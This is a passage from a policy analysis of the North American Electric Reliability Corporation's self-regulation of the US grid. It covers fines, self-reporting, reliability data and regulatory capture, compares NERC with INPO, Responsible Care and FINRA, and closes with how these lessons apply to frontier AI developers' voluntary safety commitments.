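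The saving is less obvious, because a company that gets caught must still fix the problem. Suppose checking and correcting all its line ratings would cost the owner $2 million. Putting off the work for five years would save the owner the cost of financing it, which is worth about $574,000 at 7 percent a year. That is almost five times the expected fine. With a 50 percent chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed about $1.15 million to make the delay unprofitable. The Entergy penalty is just above that amount, but most of the other 2025 penalties are below it.

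The comparison looks worse for recurring work. A utility that skips tree trimming for five years will eventually have to clear the trees but may never have to pay for all the visits it missed.

The discount for self-reporting seems similarly weak. In the illustration, an owner that reports its violation pays $240,000. If it says nothing, gets caught and then cooperates fully, it pays $270,000. Reporting therefore saves money only if the owner thinks its chance of being caught is at least 89 percent. A larger discount would help, but a company confident that nobody will look still has little financial reason to report a serious violation.

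Companies nevertheless report many violations, which suggests that this calculation leaves something out. For minor violations, the lighter tracks largely remove the fear of a fine. A continuing violation becomes more expensive each day, and an employee may reveal it. Managers may also worry about closer audits, bad publicity or lawsuits after a blackout. Many engineers want the grid to work, and they may use the threat of a fine to persuade their managers to pay for maintenance.

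Financial incentives also depend on who pays. When a state commission sets a utility's prices, it can stop the utility from passing a fine on to customers, so shareholders bear the cost. But the commission will often let the utility recover compliance costs from customers, and perhaps earn a profit on new equipment. Shareholders may then lose more from a small fine than from an expensive compliance program, so even small fines can deter violations.

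A power plant that sells into a competitive market is not guaranteed to recover its compliance costs. It may have to pay them out of its own profits, which helps explain why some plant owners wanted guaranteed cost recovery before they had to protect their equipment against freezing. Fines for these companies would probably have to be larger to have the same effect as fines for companies with guaranteed cost recovery.

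Fining public bodies raises a different problem because they have no shareholders to bear the loss. When the Imperial Irrigation District pays a fine, the money ultimately comes from its customers or other public funds. The fine may still embarrass its managers, but those who pay it are often the people the standards are supposed to protect.

Large penalties do not always prevent other violations either. PacifiCorp agreed in December 2011 to pay FERC $3.925 million over 23 requirements in 15 standards, mostly about preparing for and responding to emergencies. According to FERC's staff, the company also violated the line-rating standard from 2009 until 2017. The 2011 settlement covered different problems, so the continued violation does not prove that the penalty had no effect, but the penalty evidently did not lead the company to find and correct all its other violations.

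The deterrent against misleading auditors may be the weakest. Audits that rely on companies' own evidence work only if companies fear the consequences of lying. In October 2025 FERC approved a settlement with the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power over allegations that it had intentionally given WECC false, inaccurate or misleading information during a 2020 audit. The department neither admitted nor denied the allegations, but agreed to pay $350,000 and submit compliance reports for at least two years. The law firm Baker Botts called this a "rare instance" of such a penalty in *FERC Fines Electric Utility for Providing False Information to NERC Regional Entity* (2025). The settlement came five years after the audit, and the fine was less than a quarter of the maximum daily fine for one violation.

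## Whether mandatory standards changed conduct and reliability

Even small fines could have changed how utilities behave. Since 2007, utilities may have complied more often, taken reliability more seriously or had fewer failures, but any one of these could have happened without the others. For example, a utility could keep perfect records and still black out a city because its equipment had the wrong settings.

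### Whether companies comply more

Comparing the number of violations before and after 2007, when the standards became mandatory, would be misleading. Recorded violations rose by more than three-quarters between NERC's trial program in 2000 and 2008, the first full year of binding rules, but compliance probably did not get worse. By 2008 there were more requirements to break, and more companies had to look for violations and report them. Later counts have the same problem, because NERC keeps adding standards and registering new companies.

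The evidence is better on what companies do after breaking a rule. From the start of 2020 to November 2024, companies themselves reported about 85 percent of known violations, according to NERC's *Supplemental Filing of the North American Electric Reliability Corporation* (2024). They also fixed most violations quickly.

| When the company finished the repair | Share of violations |
|---|---|
| Before reporting the violation | 43% |
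| Within six months of reporting it | 32% |
| Six to twelve months after reporting it | 9% |
| Later, or not yet | 16% |

This is a real change from the voluntary years, when a company outside NERC's trial program did not have to report a violation or prove that it had fixed the problem.

But the 85 percent is a share of the violations that somebody found. If companies reported 850 violations and auditors found another 150, the share would be 85 percent whether companies had committed 1,000 violations or 3,000.

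NERC also points out that since 2020 FERC's staff have asked it to withdraw only 13 of 4,884 compliance exceptions, which it calls a "99.7% success rate". This shows that FERC's staff seldom objected to NERC's decision to treat a violation as minor, but not whether the companies broke the same rule again.

Trends in serious and repeated violations would be more informative. Compliance exceptions made up 74 percent of the cases NERC closed in this period, but that figure is an average over almost five years, so it cannot show a trend. It also depends on how the Regional Entities rate risk. A better measure would follow the same companies and requirements over time and count each company's repeat violations.

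FERC has wanted better measures since at least 2014, when it found the reliability benefit of the find-and-fix track "difficult to gauge". The next year it told NERC to measure improvements, such as in how quickly companies detect and repair minor violations, as First and Faugust recount. In 2024 FERC was still asking for adequate measures of whether the program was working.

### Whether the grid fails less

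One of the most direct measures of the grid's performance is how well its protection systems work. These systems use relays, devices that detect a fault and disconnect the affected equipment within a fraction of a second. A relay that disconnects a healthy line, or fails to disconnect a faulty one, has "misoperated" and can turn a small fault into a larger outage. NERC's *2025 State of Reliability* (2025) reports how many times protection systems operated in total and how many times they misoperated. The last column is calculated from those counts.

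| Year | Operations | Misoperations | Misoperation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 18,296 | 1,170 | 6.4% |
| 2021 | 17,454 | 1,172 | 6.7% |
| 2022 | 17,809 | 1,154 | 6.5% |
| 2023 | 17,871 | 1,118 | 6.3% |
| 2024 | 19,370 | 1,085 | 5.6% |

NERC found that the 2024 misoperation rate was significantly lower than in the previous four years. However, a little under half of the fall since 2020 came from an increase in operations. If misoperations had stayed at their 2020 level of 1,170, the rate would still have dropped to 6.0 percent. More operations can lower the rate on their own because some misoperations happen when there is no fault on the grid, and these do not become more common when protection systems operate more often.

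The misoperation rate can change for many reasons, as it did in the Northeast. Misoperations there rose from 145 in 2023 to 191 in 2024 while total operations fell, so the rate rose from 8.3 to 12.3 percent. NERC attributes part of the increase in misoperations to flooding, repeated failures of equipment that companies had not finished fixing, and a change in how one company reported misoperations. It thinks total operations may have fallen because of better weather, tree trimming or new equipment, which all help the grid but raise the misoperation rate.

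Other measures in the same report are mixed:

- Failed protection equipment caused significantly fewer outages per transmission circuit in 2024 than in the previous four years, but there was no significant change for transformers.
- Reported disturbances on the transmission system fell from 70 in 2023 to 60 in 2024, and those involving a misoperation fell from 46 to 34.
- The average severity of a misoperation did not change significantly over five years.

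People who work on misoperations give fines little credit for reducing them. In *Addressing Misoperations Risk Through Data Quality, Outreach, and Collaboration*, Bernhagen credits the three activities in the title with lowering the Midwest's misoperation rate to nearly 6 percent in 2024, its lowest in six years. NERC similarly cites task forces and workshops. The old voluntary council could also have run workshops, but engineers may get their managers' attention more easily when a problem could become a violation.

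Conventional power plants have become less reliable. Unplanned outages and breakdowns took away 9.2 percent of their potential output in 2025, compared with a usual 7 to 8 percent, according to NERC's latest review (American Public Power Association, 2026). Coal plants and efficient gas plants were mainly responsible. Most large coal units are over 40 years old (Utility Dive, 2026), and reliability standards do not require owners to replace old plants. It would be unfair to blame the standards for aging boilers or to credit them with every improvement in relays.

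### What is missing without a comparison group

Most of NERC's current measures cover only the past five years, so they cannot show what changed when standards became mandatory in 2007. *Where Are We After 10 Years of Bulk Electric System Reliability Standards?*, a compliance consultant's review in Power Magazine, covers a longer period. It cites NERC's finding that transmission failures unrelated to weather were cutting off customers less often. It also calls the improvement since the 2003 blackout "notable", though almost any year would compare well with 2003. Hines, Apt and Talukdar (2009) found in *Large Blackouts in North America* that large blackouts had not become less frequent between 1984 and 2006, before the rules were binding.

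Even a clear fall after 2007 would have several possible explanations. Over the same years, companies installed digital relays and better monitoring, the mix of power plants changed, and the weather varied. The standards also became enforceable for every registered company on the same day, so there was no similar group still under voluntary rules to compare them with.

Researchers could get partial evidence by comparing breakdowns before and after 2007 at power plants just below the 75 MVA size limit, which mostly escaped the standards, with those at plants just above it. A narrower study could test what fines add by comparing federal power agencies, which are immune from fines, with companies that can be fined. NERC's annual report makes neither comparison because it covers industry-wide trends, not individual companies.

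### Major failures under binding rules

On September 8, 2011, the loss of a single high-voltage line in Arizona led to a blackout for about 2.7 million customers in the Southwest and Mexico. The standards had been enforceable for four years and required operators to run the grid so that it could survive the loss of any one line. Yet several of the organizations that FERC later penalized had neglected basic planning or monitoring.

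The winter storms of 2021 and 2022 point to a different weakness. Grid operators sometimes must deliberately cut off customers to prevent a wider collapse. NERC totals these emergency cutoffs each year.

| Year | Hours with deliberate power cuts | Electricity not delivered (gigawatt-hours) |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 71 | 1,015.5 |
| 2022 | 56.5 | 96.2 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 |
| 2024 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The first binding cold-weather standard took effect in April 2023, after both storms, so the storms arguably did not test NERC's enforcement. They still count against the self-regulatory model, because writing rules is half of an SRO's job and NERC had been able to write a binding one since before the 2011 freeze.

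The power grid has been more reliable in winter since the standard took effect. In January 2024, storms brought record-low temperatures and high demand, but operators did not have to cut off customers. Power plants also performed better in the hardest winter week of 2025, an improvement the American Public Power Association attributes partly to weatherization. Texas got through two storms that year, though they were milder than those of 2021 and 2022, according to Texas RE's *2025 Assessment of Reliability Performance*.

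The binding standard may well have helped, but so did other things. Texas passed its own weatherization law in 2021. In January 2024, the Pacific Northwest could import an average of 4,900 megawatts over five days because the storm had spared the southern part of the western grid. The danger also remains. Robb (2026), NERC's chief executive, told Congress that the grid had performed well by most measures but had come through some close calls, including Winter Storm Fern.

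### Paperwork or learning

Rules can also work through a company's habits, often called its compliance culture. A utility that has to show its relays have the right settings might make a manager responsible, and the manager might introduce an internal control, such as a monthly comparison of the settings on the equipment with those on file. The utility would then find a wrong setting within weeks, instead of years later through an audit or a blackout.

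Critics argue that audits produce paperwork and fear instead. According to Power Magazine's account of the early years, companies that could explain their practices well learned at their first audits that explanations did not count without documents. Some managers assigned compliance to junior engineers or health and safety staff as an extra duty, without really understanding what the job involved. The article estimated that compliance cost a small company $40,000 to $50,000 and could easily cost a large transmission company hundreds of thousands of dollars.

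NERC's program had imposed about $47.8 million in penalties by the end of 2016, an average of less than $4,000 a year for each of the roughly 1,300 registered companies. Companies evidently changed their behavior far more than the average fine would explain. It is less clear how much of their extra spending went into maintaining the grid and how much into proving that they had maintained it.

According to NERC, paperwork grows because when its staff or FERC's staff ask a question about one case, the Regional Entities often add that question to the information requests they send other companies, whether or not it is relevant. Minimal-risk cases took more than 16 months on average to get from the first report to FERC, although the company had usually fixed the problem long before. NERC says the information is often too old by then for anyone to learn much from it.

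NERC replies to the critics that companies now find most violations themselves and often fix them before telling anyone. This could mean that internal controls are working, or that companies readily report minor violations that carry no penalty and stay quiet about serious ones. Measuring how long violations last before companies find them, and what auditors find at companies that have reported nothing, would help distinguish between these explanations.

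David Hilt, a former head of compliance at NERC who helped investigate the 2003 blackout, told Power Magazine that the greatest threat to reliability was "complacency", the belief that mandatory standards had taken care of the problem.

### Suspending enforcement to speed up votes

By 2024 NERC had decided that fear of violations was slowing its rule-writing. Robb told a FERC conference that companies had to answer data requests, carry open violations on their books and report them to their boards, sometimes for a long time. He said this "naturally impedes their appetite for more requirements". Companies voting on new standards therefore wanted to know in great detail how they could comply.

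In November 2024 NERC told FERC that it would suspend enforcement of some new standards for a limited time after they took effect. Companies would still have to follow these standards, and Regional Entities could still monitor them, but a company acting in good faith would not be charged with a violation. NERC defined good faith as "a sincere intention to comply" after a serious assessment of how the standard applied to the company. A company that did not meet this definition would lose its protection, and its Regional Entity would take that into account when deciding how to monitor it.

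NERC listed criteria it might use to choose these standards. A suitable standard would be new or heavily revised and deal with a high-priority risk. It would also probably require new technology, be technically very complex, or address a problem for which experts had not agreed on the best solution. During the suspension, NERC would look for unclear or ineffective wording and correct it before full enforcement began.

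The ISO/RTO Council (2024), which represents regional grid operators, strongly supported the plan. A group of public power and generator associations supported it more cautiously, in comments that the American Public Power Association (2024) published, and wanted NERC to keep to its existing rules of procedure. Their support is weak evidence that the plan will make the grid safer, because the plan protects their own members from penalties. FERC later accepted NERC's wider performance review without discussing the plan in detail, according to First and Faugust.

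The latest cold-weather standard was the first to have its enforcement suspended, from October 1, 2025, as Texas RE's *Extreme Weather Response Risk Element* notes. The suspension covers requirements that depend on the extreme cold temperature an owner calculates for each generating unit, according to guidance WECC presented to companies. Industry voters had rejected two earlier drafts, T&D World's *NERC Files Proposed Reliability Standard EOP-012-3* (2025) reports, and NERC's board had to use its special powers to finish the standard. The case is therefore not evidence that suspending enforcement wins votes.

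In February 2026 a NERC manager said suspensions were for rare circumstances only, according to RTO Insider's *NERC Compliance Director Clarifies New Abeyance Rule* (2026). But by September NERC had issued separate guidance on enforcement discretion for parts of the ride-through standard for solar, wind and battery plants, citing industry-wide constraints. ReliabilityFirst's *CMEP Monthly Update Letter September 2026* (2026) announced the guidance shortly before the standard's first requirements took effect.

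A forgiving start could be worth accepting if it brings in a rule years earlier. But under NERC's criteria, a forgiving start is more likely for rules on new and urgent hazards, so companies may face no threat of a penalty where a failure would do the most harm. The plan is also indirect evidence that companies care about enforcement, since they would be unlikely to reject drafts over violations they did not mind committing. However, their fear of enforcement affects how they vote as well as how they run the grid.

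### Nuclear operators: peer review without fines

The nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), imposes no fines. Utilities founded it in 1979, after the partial meltdown of a reactor at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, that March threatened the whole industry. Joseph Rees's study of INPO, *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), takes its title from the companies' belief that another serious accident at any plant could turn the public and the government against all of them.

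INPO sends teams to inspect each plant, usually for about two weeks. The teams include experienced staff from other utilities, who watch operators at work and compare the plant with the best in the industry. INPO then rates the plant and keeps its reports confidential so that plant staff will speak openly, but the chief executives of the nuclear utilities learn one another's ratings at a yearly meeting.

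An executive with a poor rating therefore has to face colleagues who understand the problem and whose own companies could suffer for it. A poor rating can also cost money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, can shut down a plant.

Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO's peer pressure depended on that last threat. INPO had criticized the plant's management for years without getting the changes it wanted. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the utility's leaders a harsh assessment of its management, and the top executives soon left.

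Rees concluded that INPO had done a great deal to make American nuclear plants safer. He studied the organization closely but had no comparison group, since every American nuclear utility had joined. INPO's contribution is also hard to isolate because the NRC tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island and operators gained experience.

### Chemical companies: a promise without penalties

Research on the chemical industry has a comparison group, which the other two cases lack. In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of chemical companies everywhere. In 1988 the American industry's trade association started a program called Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes on matters such as pollution prevention and process safety. But members assessed their own progress, and the association did not punish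 those that fell behind.

Many chemical companies did not belong to the association, so Andrew King and Michael Lenox could compare members with nonmembers in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the emissions that factories reported to the government from 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part in Responsible Care, so King and Lenox looked at how fast companies improved as well as how much they polluted. They found no evidence that the program sped up its members' improvement. If anything, members improved more slowly than nonmembers.

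They suggested that without penalties, a company could benefit from the program's reputation while doing little to earn it. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later used a different method and also found poor results for pollution. In *Does Industry Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?* (2013), they estimated that members' plants raised their toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent relative to similar plants owned by nonmembers.

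But in *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents* (2013), the same two researchers estimated that membership in the program prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants. Both studies covered 1988 to 2001, before the association required outside checks. The results may differ because an explosion damages the company's own plant and frightens the public, while routine emissions do the company little harm.

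In the mid-2000s the association began to require members to have outside auditors certify their management systems. In *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (2019), Martina Vidovic, Michael Delgado and Neha Khanna found that the requirement led to no significant reduction in members' pollution on average.

### Sanctions, shared fate and outside checks

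The main differences between these programs are in who checks and what a company risks by doing badly.

| Program | Who checks | What a poor performer risks |
|---|---|---|
| Grid since 2007 | Regional Entities, with FERC able to step in | Fines, compulsory repairs and closer monitoring |
| Nuclear operators | Teams that include staff from other utilities | Embarrassment before other chief executives, higher premiums and action by the NRC |
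| Responsible Care before certification | The company itself | Very little |
| Responsible Care after certification | An outside auditor | Loss of certification, and possibly of membership |

Sanctions don't have to be fines. INPO doesn't fine utilities, but the people who control a utility's budget learn of a bad rating, and a federal agency can close the plant. Chemical companies faced no comparable sanctions. The power grid falls between these cases because companies can be fined, but the fines are usually small.

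Shared fate gives companies a reason to care about one another's conduct but not the means to change it. Bhopal hurt the whole chemical industry's reputation, but Responsible Care still did not reduce members' emissions. Electric utilities had always been exposed to their neighbors' failures, but peer pressure did not prevent the 2003 blackout. The nuclear industry combined shared fate with inspections and a credible threat of closure. Showing that one AI developer's accident would hurt the others is therefore not enough to show that self-regulation would work.

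How well outside checks work seems to depend on what the checker examines. Responsible Care auditors certify that a company has a suitable management system, but a company can have one without reducing its emissions. INPO's teams spend much of their time watching people run the plant. Grid audits include some site visits and interviews but rely heavily on documents, so, as with Responsible Care, a company could pass without performing any better.

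INPO and FERC also disagree about secrecy. INPO keeps its findings confidential because it believes plant staff will hide problems if the public can read about them. FERC has insisted on publishing even minor violations so that outsiders can check on NERC. Confidentiality is easier to defend for nuclear plants because the NRC runs its own inspections and publishes the results, so the public does not have to rely on INPO.

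## Whether the industry controls its own regulator

The companies that NERC regulates vote on its rules, help choose its board and supply most of the evidence for its audits. Critics worry about capture, in which a regulator serves the industry it regulates instead of the public.

People often use "regulatory capture" to describe any decision they dislike. In 2024 Mark Christie, then a FERC commissioner, lost a 2–1 vote on a transmission planning rule. According to Utility Dive, he wrote that economics textbooks should feature the rule as a case study in regulatory capture, and he blamed lobbying by special interests.

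A decision the industry liked is evidence of capture only if it left the public worse off and the industry's influence explains it better than new evidence or a good argument does. Even then, a single decision could be a mistake, so a critic also needs to show a pattern. The changes that voters won to the ride-through standard for solar and wind plants would not meet this test, because the voters had identified a real technical problem with older plants.

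An industry can influence its regulator through votes on rules, seats on the board, money, staff careers and control of information.

### Votes on the rules

Because a standard needs two-thirds of the weighted vote to pass, it may require only what most companies already do. Suppose 12 transmission owners have equal votes. Three inspect the trees along their lines twice a year, six inspect them once a year, and three inspect them every other year. If each owner votes only for a rule it already meets, a rule requiring two inspections a year fails with 25 percent of the vote, while a rule requiring one passes with 75 percent.

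The yearly rule is still useful because it binds the three laggards, whose lines are probably the most dangerous to everyone else. But these voters would never pass a stricter rule, even if it would prevent many more blackouts. Real voters are less predictable, because a careful company may want a strict rule to protect itself from its neighbors or to raise a competitor's costs.

The first cold-weather standard, from 2021, roughly fits the pattern. By 2019 about two-thirds of the plant owners and operators surveyed already had some provisions for winter, and the standard left the harder job of correcting vulnerable equipment to a later version.

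FERC's orders are the main check on weak standards. FERC has issued many, which suggests that the industry's drafts often fell short but that the industry did not have final say. Nobody seems to have compared each standard with what companies were doing before they voted on it, so it is hard to say how often NERC's rules merely confirm common practice.

### Seats on the board

Companies once had seats on NERC's board as well, but in 2001 an independent board replaced the 37 members who represented stakeholders. The board of FINRA, the self-regulatory body for brokerage firms, still includes 10 industry governors alongside 12 public ones, according to Thomas. Industry governors must have a current or recent association with a member firm, and public governors cannot have a material business relationship with one.

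A scandal in the securities industry shows why public seats on governing boards matter. In 1994, dealers on the Nasdaq stock market were found to be avoiding prices in odd eighths of a dollar, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's predecessor, was responsible for policing those dealers. The SEC responded by requiring more diversity on governing boards, including seats for the public (Thomas, 2026, *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*).

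NERC's trustees are formally more independent than FINRA's governors, but stakeholders still help choose them. A trustee who wants another term may therefore hesitate to anger the industry.

The best evidence that the trustees will act against the voters is their use of special powers to finish the ride-through and cold-weather standards. In both cases FERC had ordered NERC to act, so the trustees may have been more worried about FERC than about the industry. NERC also had an independent board in 2013, when it dropped its first cold-weather project, so taking away the companies' board seats did not ensure that NERC would deal with a known hazard before FERC told it to.

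### Money and careers

A utility cannot retaliate for a penalty by withholding its fees from NERC, because the fees are compulsory. Electricity users ultimately pay them through their bills, and FERC approves NERC's budget each year. Companies can still argue for a smaller budget, which could mean fewer auditors, but they have to persuade FERC. Although electricity users pay for NERC, their two voting segments are chronically short of members.

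FINRA depends more directly on the companies it regulates. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that FINRA's $1.3 billion budget comes from industry fees and that Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused it of favoring the brokerage firms that fund it. Critics also see a conflict of interest in FINRA spending the fines it collects, but that conflict would push it to fine companies too much, while people usually fear that a captured regulator will be too lenient.

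There is very little evidence on careers at NERC. An auditor who hopes to work for a utility might go easy on it, or might be strict to show thorough knowledge of the standards. To find out, researchers would have to match staff members' earlier and later jobs with the cases they handled, and no such study of NERC appears to exist. The volunteers who help draft the standards have a more immediate tie to the industry, since many work for companies that will have to follow the rules.

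Strict limits on hiring from the industry would keep a regulator from employing many of the people who understand frontier AI models best, because only a few companies build them. The Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, the Commerce Department unit that evaluates these models, because he had once worked for Anthropic, Kahn reports. The next director resigned after about three months, for reasons that were not public.

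### The names of cybersecurity violators

The sharpest dispute about NERC's independence is over what the public is told about violations. NERC used to remove the company's name and other details from the notices of cybersecurity penalties it published. Power Magazine's *FERC, NERC Want to Disclose Names, Penalties for Cybersecurity Reliability Violations* reported that on August 27, 2019, staff at FERC and NERC proposed to publish the company's name, the standards it had violated and the size of the penalty. The proposal would still withhold which specific requirements within a standard the company had broken.

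Mabee (2019), a private citizen who researches grid security, praised FERC and NERC for seeking more transparency and submitted an alternative proposal. According to the campaign website that published his comments, outside scrutiny of both the violators and the regulatory system is critical to grid security.

Utilities objected to the plan that October in comments filed by the Joint Trade Associations (2019), a coalition of industry groups. The coalition conceded that transparency might have some value but warned that it could also help "malicious actors". A company's name and the standard it violated could tell an attacker where to look for a weakness, especially if the company had similar problems elsewhere. The coalition also included the Electricity Consumers Resource Council, which represents large industrial users, so some customers' representatives opposed the plan too.

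In September 2020, after receiving 77 sets of comments, the staff abandoned their proposal to release more information about cybersecurity violations. They decided to treat all such information as confidential, and NERC stopped publishing even the redacted notices. FERC would also refuse to release it under the Freedom of Information Act. The law firm Morgan Lewis (2020) attributed the reversal to "significant pushback from the regulated community".

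Tyson Slocum of the consumer group Public Citizen called the new policy "a complete 180", Utility Dive reported. He argued that customers pay for almost all of a utility's cybersecurity and deserve to know when it falls short. He thought utilities' real fear was embarrassment in front of their shareholders. He pointed out that nobody had reported a surge in attacks on Duke Energy or Pacific Gas & Electric after the press named them as violators in 2019. But two companies are a small sample, and a skilled attacker who used the information might go unnoticed.

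FERC's spokesperson replied that security concerns outweighed any benefit of disclosure. She added that Section 215 relies mainly on the prospect of substantial penalties, not public scrutiny, to make companies comply. This reply would be more convincing if NERC's penalties were larger. FERC itself had insisted in 2015 that publishing minor violations helped outsiders oversee NERC.

The episode is good evidence of industry influence but weaker evidence of capture, because security was a plausible public reason for the decision. FERC and NERC could have protected companies with unrepaired weaknesses by delaying publication until the repairs were complete. They chose a much broader rule, which makes capture harder to detect. Most violations NERC finds concern cybersecurity, and outsiders can no longer check whether NERC treats large utilities more leniently than small ones in these cases.

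### What scholars have found

The academic literature on capture at NERC is thin. The main critique, *Grid Reliability in the Electric Era* (Macey, Welton and Wiseman, 2024), notes that scholars have paid the organization little attention. It argues that self-regulation was good enough when regulated monopolies managed nearly every part of electricity production. NERC justified self-regulation then by pointing to the utilities' expertise, clear measures of accountability, and an overlap between the companies' interests and the public's.

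Macey and colleagues believe that these justifications no longer hold, because climate change requires expertise outside NERC's field and competition has changed the companies' incentives. Congress made the standards binding partly because competition had weakened peer pressure. Binding rules can make a company follow a standard, but they don't help much if the companies that vote on the standard no longer want what the public needs. The slow work on standards for inverters and for power plants in freezing weather is consistent with this, though FERC was also slow to order those standards.

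In *Beyond regulatory capture*, Slayton and Clark-Ginsberg question whether capture is the right way to think about the problem. The knowledge needed to regulate a complex industry often exists only inside it, so a regulator that kept its distance might write bad rules. They argue that the usual focus on capture has limited understanding of how expertise works in regulation, and they describe regulators and companies as producing expertise together. This helps explain why contact between NERC and utilities is not suspicious in itself, but it does not show whether the companies also use their expertise to get weaker rules.

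Neither work settles how often NERC's decisions favor the industry at the public's expense. To find out, researchers might compare the drafts that NERC's engineers wrote with the versions that passed, then ask independent engineers whether each change weakened the rule.

### The case against FINRA

Researchers can test FINRA more easily because it publishes a lot about individual brokers. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label high-risk firms "restricted", it labeled none. SLCG Economic Consulting examined public records of customer complaints, regulatory actions and ties to brokers from expelled firms, and found at least 13 firms that it thought deserved the label, according to Kahn. SLCG advises securities litigation firms, which may benefit from criticism of brokers. But others can check its work against the same public records, which they can't do for NERC's cybersecurity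 cases.

Brad Bennett, a former head of enforcement at FINRA, has said that its fines are too low. He thinks some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. NERC's penalties have the same weakness, although FINRA can also expel a firm from the business.

Conservative critics have a different objection. The Heritage Foundation's *The Fifth Branch of Government Needs To Go* argues that Congress has given private organizations powers to regulate and tax that only government should have. The foundation's *Reforming FINRA* adds that FINRA is exempt from federal laws on freedom of information, open meetings, and public notice and comment for new rules. Its board meets in private. The objection would apply even if nobody had captured FINRA, because a body like this could be unfair to companies as well as too friendly to them. NERC is more open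 in some respects, since it publishes board papers and takes public comments on its draft standards.

Congress is considering a bill, the Restoring Accountability in Market Supervision Act, that would have the SEC take over FINRA's powers to write rules, examine firms and enforce the rules, according to The Daily Upside's *Congress Weighs Axing FINRA. But Is SEC Ready to Pick Up the Slack?*. Doubts about FINRA come from both parties. At a hearing in March 2026, Brad Sherman, the senior Democrat on the House subcommittee for capital markets, asked whether FINRA should become part of the SEC (Longo, 2026, *Dem Lawmaker Questions If Finra Should Be Folded into SEC*). The change would be expensive for the government because FINRA's budget is almost as large as the SEC's.

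Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader ...*, takes a position between abolition and Hassabis's proposal. He thinks an SRO could be part of AI regulation but never all of it. He worries that a badly designed system would lock in advantages for a few established companies and their investors, at the public's expense.

The power grid partly supports Steele's view, because NERC has a narrow job alongside state and federal agencies that regulate much of the industry directly. People who cite NERC in favor of an AI body should also explain who would do the rest of the regulating.

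### Whether a government agency would do better

Companies can influence government agencies too. In the United States, state commissions decide how much profit many electric utilities may earn. Congress's repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act allowed utilities to make political donations in 30 states. The Center for Growth and Opportunity's *Power Play* describes a study by Van Orden that compared these states with the other 20. Utilities increased their donations by only $45,000 a year, but commissions then allowed them about $4 million a year in additional returns, or roughly $90 for every extra dollar donated.

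This study is better evidence of capture than anything available on NERC, because it has a comparison group and measures what the industry gained. The commissions are public bodies, and utilities do not vote on their decisions. The study therefore shows that keeping companies off a regulator's board is not enough to prevent capture, though it does not show that a federal AI agency would be equally easy to influence.

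Thomas argues that technology companies already shape AI policy through "opaque lobbying", and that an SRO would replace this with a formal public process. The dispute over cybersecurity names partly supports him, because utilities made their case in public written comments. Critics could see what the industry had asked for and that it had won.

But an SRO is more likely to add a formal channel for influence than to replace lobbying. Utilities can vote against a standard at NERC, then oppose it at FERC, and still lobby Congress. An AI developer would have the same options unless the law restricted them.

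### Which safeguards have evidence behind them

The best-supported safeguard is a supervisor that can order stronger rules and insist on getting them. FERC's orders changed some of NERC's standards, including the exemptions in the cold-weather rule, and led to others that NERC had been slow to write. Congress similarly strengthened the SEC in 1975 after self-regulation had left gaps in the securities industry, giving it more power to change SROs' rules, write its own and enforce the law directly, according to a Cato Institute essay. But a supervisor has to use its powers, which FERC was slow to do on cold weather.

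Some evidence also supports a power to override the industry's vote, which NERC's board used to finish two difficult standards. Publishing individual cases helps outsiders find lenient enforcement, as the analysis of FINRA's "restricted" label shows, but it is less clear that it makes a regulator stricter.

The evidence for independent boards is weaker. The odd-eighths scandal is a good reason not to let an industry police itself without outsiders, but NERC's independent board still left a serious hazard unaddressed for years. Compulsory fees remove an obvious way to threaten a regulator and are probably worth having for that reason alone, but nobody has measured their effect. There is no evidence from NERC that limits on staff careers help.

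These safeguards would matter more in an AI SRO because it would have so few members. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, while Thomas expects an AI body to have perhaps a dozen. He thinks the public and the supervising agency could watch a dozen companies more closely. But AI lobbyist Joseph Hoefer, in the Washington Examiner article *Trump’s FINRA for AI sounds odd, but it may be our best shot* (2026), considers capture an especially serious risk in so small a group. If 12 developers had equal votes and passing a rule took a two-thirds majority, any five of them could block it.

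## What binds frontier AI developers today

As of December 2026, California is the only American state with a safety law for frontier AI developers in force. Similar laws in New York and Illinois take effect on January 1, 2027. A developer that sells in Europe must also comply with the EU AI Act, which allows far larger fines. The state laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow its own safety framework, but they don't set a level of safety that models must meet. Much of what binds a developer therefore still comes from commitments it wrote itself.

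### Promises a company can take back

In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, dropped a safety guarantee for its new model releases. Thomas, who considered the guarantee the strongest in the industry, quotes Anthropic as saying that, given how fast AI was advancing, the company did not feel "it made sense for us to make unilateral commitments" while competitors were "blazing ahead".

Thomas's conclusion that competition left Anthropic no choice goes further than the quotation supports, because the company could have kept the guarantee and accepted slower releases or fewer customers. But the explanation resembles what happened on the grid in the 1990s, when competition gave companies a reason to keep less spare generating capacity. According to Thomas, OpenAI faced the same problem and spent less time on safety tests before release.

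In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang, Klyman and colleagues studied 16 companies that had made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden administration, most of them in 2023. They turned the commitments into a rubric and scored each company on what it had disclosed publicly. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and the average was just over half. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, which a thief would need in order to copy it. The average score for that commitment was 17 percent, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

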